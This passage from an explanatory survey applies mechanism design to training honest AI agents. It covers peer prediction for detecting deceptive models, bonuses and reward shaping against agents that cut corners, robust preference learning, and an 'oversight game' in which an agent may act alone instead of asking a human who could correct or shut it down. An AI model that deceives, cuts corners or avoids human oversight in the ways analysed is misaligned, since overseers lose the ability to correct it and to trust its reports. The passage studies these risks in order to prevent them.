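Models trained on similar data may well share misconceptions that work like this cue, and a weak expert is less likely to recognise them. The results by subject are consistent with this concern. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Other differences between subjects could also explain the pattern. Qiu and colleagues checked that the method doesn't simply reward similar answers. It still detected deception when the participants came from different model families and when there were as many deceptive models as honest ones.

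### Dominantly truthful mechanisms

Some peer-prediction schemes offer a guarantee closer to dominance. In *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021), Kong calls a scheme dominantly truthful if honest reporting gives a participant the highest expected payment whatever the others do, and is strictly better than uninformative reporting if the others are honest.

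Kong's earlier paper, *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), describes a scheme of this kind that needs neither an expert nor any knowledge of the participants' beliefs. Two models answer a set of similar questions with C possible answers each. The scheme divides the questions into two batches of at least C and counts how often each pair of answers occurs in each batch. The payment is the product of the determinants of the two tables of counts. For yes-or-no questions, a table's determinant is

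(both say "yes") × (both say "no") − (only the first says "yes") × (only the second says "yes").

In the earlier example, honest models both say "yes" with probability 0.34, both say "no" with probability 0.34, and disagree in each direction with probability 0.16. The corresponding determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If the models misreport, the average payment is proportional to

(a × b × 0.09)²,

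where a depends only on the first model's strategy and b only on the second's. The factor a is 1 for a model that is always honest, 0.8 for one that reverses a random tenth of its answers, and 0 for one that always says "yes". Because the factors multiply, no value of b can make a smaller a more profitable.

This is weak dominance, so the margin can be zero. If the second model answers at random, b is 0 and the first model's average reward is zero whatever it does. Two models that both answer at random are therefore still in equilibrium. A model that always reports the opposite of its own answer has a = −1 and gets the same reward as an honest one, because the formula squares the product. To tell these two apart, the designer needs another source of information, such as a few questions with known answers.

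The guarantee also covers only strategies based on a model's own answer. If the second model follows the shared cue, the first earns nothing on average by being honest, but if it follows the cue too, it earns nearly eight times as much as two honest models would. Honesty is then not dominant, so this scheme doesn't solve the problem of shared errors either.

The scheme works only if the questions are similar, the set of possible answers is small and each model uses the same strategy throughout. Its payments are also very noisy. With the minimum of four yes-or-no questions, the payment in the example is 0 about 92% of the time and otherwise 1 or −1, with an average of about 0.03. A designer would need about 300 such sets, or 1,200 questions, before the average payment for honesty was two standard errors above zero. Free-form answers have far too many possible values for such a table, though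 the scheme by Qiu and colleagues can handle them.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* rewards mutual information, a standard measure of how much one answer reveals about another. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that a scheme can't simply compute this reward from the reports, because no fixed number of questions gives an estimate that is exactly right on average. Determinants avoid this problem because they involve only sums and products of probabilities. A designer who wants to reward mutual information exactly must either collect unlimited data or, like Qiu and colleagues, get the probabilities from an expert and accept the expert's errors.

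## Building guarantees that tolerate reward error

A designer can sometimes strengthen a guarantee that has a small margin or holds only in equilibrium. Some methods change the rewards so that the desired behaviour persists under larger errors. Others search for behaviour that does tolerably well under every reward the designer considers possible.

### Promised bonuses

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who can promise payments that depend on what the players do, but can't change a game's rules or forbid any action. In Game B, the outsider could promise 3 points to an agent that works honestly while another agent cuts corners.

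| Own action | Partner's action | Game B | Game B with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | 5 | 5 |
| C | H | 3 | 3 |
| H | C | 0 | 3 |
| C | C | 2 | 2 |

Honesty now earns 2 more than cutting corners when the partner is honest and 1 more when the partner cuts corners, so it is strictly dominant with a margin of 1. The outsider never pays if both agents are honest. By the margin rule, honesty stays dominant under any reward error below 0.5. A bonus of 4 would raise the margin to 2 and the tolerable error to 1. A larger bonus would not raise them further, because honesty would still earn only 2 more when the partner is honest. To increase that lead, the outsider would have to pay in every round.

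Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that to make a combination of actions dominant, the outsider must pay each player the most that player could gain by deviating alone. The total is zero exactly when the combination is already a Nash equilibrium. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 1, so mutual cooperation costs 2 per round. Their definition of dominance allows ties, and these payments make cooperation only as good as defection when the other player cooperates. Making cooperation better by 0.5 for each player in that case would cost 3 per round.

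A training reward is a number rather than money, so a designer can offer bonuses that an employer couldn't afford. Getting information about the agents' actions is harder. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the outsider sees every player's action, but a designer who always knew which agents had cut corners could reward honesty directly. The bonus in Game B requires less information, since the designer only has to identify the honest agent when exactly one agent cuts corners. In the programming example, the joint program fails in that case, so the designer could inspect only the failed programs, and there would be few of these once the agents were honest.

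Inspections can also be wrong. Suppose an inspection gives a bonus of b to the honest agent with probability a, and otherwise gives it to the corner-cutter. Honesty then leads by ba − 2 beside a corner-cutter and by 2 − b(1 − a) beside an honest partner. With 90% accuracy, the smaller of these leads is 0.7 for a bonus of 3 and reaches its maximum of 1.6 for a bonus of 4. With a bonus above 20, even (H,H) would stop being an equilibrium, because an agent with an honest partner would expect to earn more by cutting corners and sometimes receiving the bonus by mistake. If agents can coordinate over many rounds, a bonus above 7 is already too large, because two agents that take turns cutting corners average more than the 5 they get from honesty.

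Bonuses for off-path cases also don't protect against errors on the equilibrium path. If the proxy raises the reward for C against H from 3 to 6, an agent with an honest partner prefers to cut corners, whatever the designer promises for H against C. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that a free promise is generally impossible when players have private information.

Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, consider bonuses that depend on the history of play and come out of the designer's payoff. They distinguish improving the best equilibrium from improving the worst. In Game B, the promise of 3 leaves the best equilibrium at a total of 10 and raises the worst from 4 to 10, because (C,C) is no longer an equilibrium. Deciding whether suitable bonuses exist is computationally hard for both aims, so this approach may not scale to large games.

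### Potential-based reward shaping

When a task takes many steps, designers often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Careless additions can change which behaviour is best. Potential-based shaping avoids this by assigning a number Ψ, the potential, to every state of the task. At each step it adds γ times the new state's potential minus the old state's potential, where γ is the discount factor. Let Ψ₀, Ψ₁ and so on be the potentials of the successive states. Over T steps, the discounted additions sum to

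(γΨ₁ − Ψ₀) + γ(γΨ₂ − Ψ₁) + … = γᵀΨ_T − Ψ₀,

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero in every final state, only −Ψ₀ remains, and no agent can influence the starting state. Each agent's total reward therefore shifts by the same amount under every combination of strategies. Like the harmless 10-point bonus, this shift leaves best replies, dominant strategies, Nash equilibria and margins unchanged.

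Researchers first proved this for single agents. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the proofs to several agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse that any shaping term that depends on the old and new states but is not potential-based changes the Nash equilibria in at least one game.

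The designer doesn't need to know the true payoffs, but does need to set the final potential to zero. Suppose the potential counts the modules an agent has drafted, γ is 1, and the designer forgets this step. If an honest agent drafts one module in the time a corner-cutter drafts four, cutting corners earns 3 extra points, enough to make it strictly dominant in Game B. The shaping terms must also use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used 1 for shaping and mostly 0.95 for learning, so the guarantee doesn't apply, though its experiments suggested the practical effect was negligible.

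Shaping preserves the equilibria of a faulty reward just as it preserves those of a correct one, so it does not make a guarantee more tolerant of error. It can, however, change which equilibrium the agents reach. Shaping a single agent's reward is equivalent to starting its learning algorithm with different value estimates, and in games like Game B the starting point determines whether agents end up honest. *SAT-MARL* warns that shaping can raise or lower performance, depending on the task and the potential.

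Rewarding one agent for another's success, by contrast, can change which strategy is dominant. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player receives the sum of both rewards. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating then earns 6 and defecting earns 4 against a cooperator, while cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 2 against a defector, so cooperation becomes strictly dominant. The added term doesn't cancel, because each player's action affects the other's reward. A designer may want this change, but the guarantee then needs a new proof.

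### Planning for a range of payoffs

Aghassi and Bertsimas (2006), in *Robust Game Theory*, analyse players who know only a set of possible payoffs. Each player picks the strategy with the best worst-case payoff over the set, given what the others do. They prove that every finite game between such players has an equilibrium if the set is bounded. A single combination of strategies that is an equilibrium under every payoff in the set would give a stronger guarantee, but it may not exist.

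To apply this idea, a designer could train each agent on the lowest reward it considers possible for each outcome. If every reward in Game B could be off by 0.5 in either direction, every reward would fall by 0.5 and the agents' incentives would stay the same. Incentives can change when some rewards are less certain than others. If the reward for C against C could be anything from −1 to 5, the worst case is −1, and honesty becomes strictly dominant. But if the reward for H against H could be anything from 2 to 8, the worst case is 2, which is less than the 3 for C against H, and cutting corners becomes strictly dominant. Worst-case training thus favours the behaviour the designer can measure most reliably, which may not be the honest one.

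### Nash learning from human feedback

The most common way of training language models on human preferences gives each answer a score and assumes that people tend to prefer the higher-scoring one. This rules out cycles, in which people prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that real preferences may contain them. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces scores with an estimate of the probability that people prefer one answer to another, and looks for a Nash equilibrium of the earlier comparison game between two policies. A penalty keeps both policies close to the original model and makes the equilibrium unique.

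The estimated probabilities are a proxy too. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes "fragile consensus", where an apparent winner depends on a margin that could be noise. In an example similar to the paper's test cases, raters seem to prefer answer 1 to answer 2 by 53% to 47%, answer 2 to answer 3 by 80% to 20%, and answer 3 to answer 1 by 80% to 20%. If the first estimate is slightly wrong and raters really favour answer 2 by 53% to 47%, answer 2 beats both others and is always the best choice. The table compares the equilibrium for the original estimates with a policy that maximises its lowest win rate over both possibilities. Both are calculated without the penalty.

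| Policy | Answers 1, 2 and 3 | Lowest win rate, estimates right | Lowest win rate, first estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original equilibrium | 47.6%, 47.6%, 4.8% | 50% | 47.1% |
| Robust policy | 0%, 95.2%, 4.8% | 48.6% | 48.6% |

The robust policy raises the guaranteed win rate by about 1.4 percentage points, but lowers the win rate by the same amount if the estimates were right. If every estimated preference probability is within δ of the truth, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons under the estimates wins at least ½ − δ under the true preferences, because the error in its win rate is an average of errors no larger than δ. Here δ is 0.06, so the original equilibrium's win rate couldn't have fallen below 44%. The error mainly affects which answers the policy gives, as the original policy gives the best answer less than half the time.

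Ahmed and colleagues consider all preferences within a chosen radius ρ of the estimates. The policy with the best worst-case performance over this set has a certified minimum win rate as long as the true preferences lie in the set. Finding that policy exactly can be computationally intractable, so they replace the problem with an easier game in which an adversary alters the preferences. Their theorem allows the game's solution to fall short of the best worst-case value by an amount that includes at least ρ/(4τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. In their first experiment, τ was 0.05 and one of the radii was 0.2, so ρ/(4τ) was 1, as large as the whole range of possible win rates. A further technical condition would remove this term.

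They state that their experiments do not verify the guarantee, but the results are encouraging. In all 60 artificial cases, each with three answers, the robust policy had a better worst case than ordinary Nash learning when the test radius matched the training radius. However, too much caution did harm, as a policy trained for a radius of 0.4 did worse on average than the ordinary one at test radii of 0.05 and 0.1. On a summarisation task judged by language models not used in training, the robust policy won five of six comparisons, with win rates from 58% to 73%, and tied the sixth.

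The designer has to choose the radius, and a small radius will not cover an error that nearly all raters share, such as a preference for confident mistakes.

### Honest reports from groups with different preferences

Preference data may also be wrong because the people who supply it have reasons to exaggerate. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider several groups, such as a company's departments, that share one fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that expresses its preferences. The provider then trains the model to maximise the groups' total value minus a penalty for departing from the original model. They show that without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting.

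The proposed remedy is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which charges each group for the loss it causes the others. Suppose the provider can train one of two models and there is no penalty.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to group 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Value to group 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 10 |

If both groups are honest, the provider trains Model 2. Group 1 gets 4 and pays nothing, because group 2 already has its favourite. If group 1 claims that Model 1 is worth 8 to it, the provider trains Model 1. Group 1 then gets 6 but pays 3 for group 2's loss, which leaves it with 3 instead of 4. In general, a group's value minus its payment equals its own value plus the values the other groups report, minus an amount it can't influence. Each group therefore wants the provider to maximise the sum of its own value and the others' reported values, and an honest report lets the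 provider do so. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, though other reports may do equally well.

Sun and colleagues also allow the provider to work with slightly distorted reports. If the distortion never exceeds ε for any answer, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting, whatever the others report. The reasoning resembles that of the 2δ bound. In the example, suppose the distortion raises group 1's reported value for Model 1 by 0.6 and lowers its reported value for Model 2 by 0.6. If group 1 reports honestly, the provider trains Model 1 and group 1 gets 3. Group 1 could have got 4 by understating its value for Model 1, a gain of 1, which is just inside the limit of 1.2. A group that knows about the distortion may therefore still lie.

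Calculating the payments exactly takes an extra training run for each group, to measure how well the others would have done without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Reusing models saved during the main run takes almost no extra computation but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Stopping the extra runs early keeps honest reporting a dominant strategy, although some groups might then receive money instead of paying it. In experiments with Llama-2 7B and two groups, honest reporting gave the highest utility in every case, but the experiments covered only two simple ways of lying.

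The guarantee applies to what the groups report, not to what the trained model does. If a group's reward model misrepresents what its members want, the provider will train on that error.

### Guarantees in potential games

A game is a potential game if some function W, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. This potential is unrelated to the one used in shaping. Game A is a potential game, with W equal to 5 when both agents are honest, 3 when one is, and 0 when neither is. Game B is also a potential game, with W equal to 5 at (H,H), 3 when only one agent is honest, and 5 at (C,C). W reflects only what each agent gains by changing its own action, so it can be equal at both equilibria even though the agents are better off in one.

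Brown and colleagues study an agent that can't see one partner's action and acts on a proxy payoff. They also give a certificate that rules out bad equilibria in potential games with at least three players and only one pure Nash equilibrium. It holds if, whatever the visible agents do, every action the proxy ranks first is also among the best according to W when the hidden partner's action is set to maximize W. The game with the proxy then has the same single pure equilibrium, and from any starting point a series of best replies leads to it.

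This condition tolerates errors of any size as long as a right action still ranks first, but it requires W to be known. Brown and colleagues note that safe proxy payoffs always exist in such games, but an agent may be unable to compute them from its own payoffs. Game B doesn't qualify because it has two pure equilibria.

They also prove a bound for potential games that holds even when there are several equilibria. It assumes that W is the group's welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the hidden partner never changes the agent's payoff by more than ε, and that the proxy stays within the range of possible payoffs. Under a learning rule with rare random mistakes, the agents spend nearly all their time in outcomes whose welfare is at least 1 − 8εN times the maximum, where N is the number of combinations of actions. If ε is 0.001 and there are three agents with three actions each, N is 27 and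 the bound is about 78%. With five such agents, N is 243 and the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, apply potential games to human control of an AI agent. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Under two conditions, an agent that gains by acting alone in some situation instead of asking can't thereby harm the human:

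- The interaction is a potential game. The human's value then consists of the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's policy.
- The remainder doesn't fall when the agent asks less. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption.

The proof takes two steps. If the agent gains from the switch, the potential rises by the same amount. The human's value changes by that rise plus the change in the remainder, and neither is negative. Much of the safety therefore comes from the assumptions. The result also holds the human's policy fixed, so it doesn't cover a human who becomes careless as the agent asks less.

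Approximate versions of these guarantees allow for reward error. If the agent's and the human's values never differ by more than δ, a switch that benefits the agent by more than 2δ also benefits the human. If their rewards consist of a common part and private parts of at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can reduce the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, this bound is 4, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 100.

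A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the agent and the human the same reward. Overman and Bayati subtract from this shared reward a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that the joint policy with the highest reward is safe and uses the least oversight needed for safety. In a simulated grid of rooms, they trained an agent to reach a goal and then declared a quarter of the open squares off limits. The agent and a simulated human learned together to avoid all of those squares, though they took a less efficient route.

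The theorem covers only the best joint policy, and the same reward has an unsafe equilibrium in which the agent never asks and the human always trusts. If either changed alone, the shared reward would only fall, by 0.1 for asking or 0.05 for overseeing. This holds even when every step is a violation with a penalty of 50. But the equilibrium is easy to escape. At an unsafe square, and counting only the current step, asking raises the expected reward once the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time. The participants in the simulation started with high rates of asking and overseeing, far from the unsafe equilibrium. A more likely failure is an incomplete list of unsafe actions, because the shared reward doesn't penalise anything the list omits.

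### Should designers insist on dominance?

Economists who design auctions, voting rules and contracts have long disagreed about how much to rely on equilibrium. The basic case for dominance, which Monderer and Tennenholtz also make, is that it doesn't require players to reach an equilibrium.

Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, study a designer who doesn't know what the participants believe about one another, and so needs a scheme that produces an acceptable outcome in equilibrium under all possible beliefs. If the designer wants one specific outcome for each combination of private information, or can make unrestricted payments, such a scheme exists only if honesty can be made each participant's best choice whatever private information the others hold, as long as the others are honest too. When nobody's payoff depends on the others' private information, this condition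 amounts to dominance, so settling for equilibrium doesn't give the designer a weaker condition to meet. The conclusion can fail if several outcomes are acceptable and payments must add up to zero.

In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) show how an equilibrium scheme can break down. A buyer and a seller both know whether a good is high or low quality, but a court can't tell. The buyer reports the quality, and the seller may challenge a report of low quality. A challenged buyer pays a fine and then receives an offer that is attractive only if the quality is high. If the buyer accepts, the lie is exposed and the seller is rewarded. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays a fine. When both know the quality for certain, the buyer tells the truth.

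Now suppose the buyer and seller each have a private signal of quality that is very occasionally wrong. If buyers always told the truth, a seller who saw high quality but heard a report of low quality would conclude that the buyer had seen low quality. The seller would then expect the buyer to refuse the offer, and wouldn't risk a challenge. But without the threat of a challenge, a buyer who saw high quality would gain by reporting low. Always telling the truth is therefore not an equilibrium, however rare the wrong signals are. Aghion and colleagues prove that any multi-stage scheme has a similar weakness if it achieves a goal that fails Maskin monotonicity, a condition that a goal must satisfy for a scheme based on ordinary Nash equilibrium to achieve it.

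Insisting on dominance, however, rules out many useful goals. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if voters may have any preferences and a voting rule without payments can select any of three or more outcomes, honesty is dominant only when the rule always follows the same voter. Payments make more goals achievable, but not all of them. The scheme by Sun and colleagues works because its goal is a sum of the groups' values. They note that the method doesn't extend to maximising the worst-off group's value or the product of the groups' values, which many people would consider fairer. Schemes that rely on equilibrium can also combine efficient decisions with payments that add up to zero, which is generally impossible with dominant strategies.

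Robustness to every possible belief may also be more than a designer needs. A developer that trains its agents together has some control over what they learn about one another, so some of the beliefs that worry economists may never arise. If the remaining doubt concerns rare errors, the designer can use Kajii and Morris's p-dominance condition, which is weaker than dominance. In Game B, making honesty dominant requires a bonus above 2 for working honestly beside a corner-cutter. A bonus of 1 lowers each agent's belief threshold from 1/2 to 1/3. If both agents have these rewards 99% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which both are honest at least 98% of the time. However, (C,C) remains an equilibrium.

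The case for dominance is stronger when one developer trains all the agents than in most markets. The developer can set training rewards freely, and they don't have to add up to zero, which removes one of the main economic objections to dominance. The developer still has to measure behaviour correctly in situations that rarely occur. If it can't, a proof of dominance relies on rewards that nobody has checked, and a well-tested equilibrium may be the safer choice. Companies whose agents meet in a market have less freedom, because payments between them cost real money and no single company sets all the rewards.
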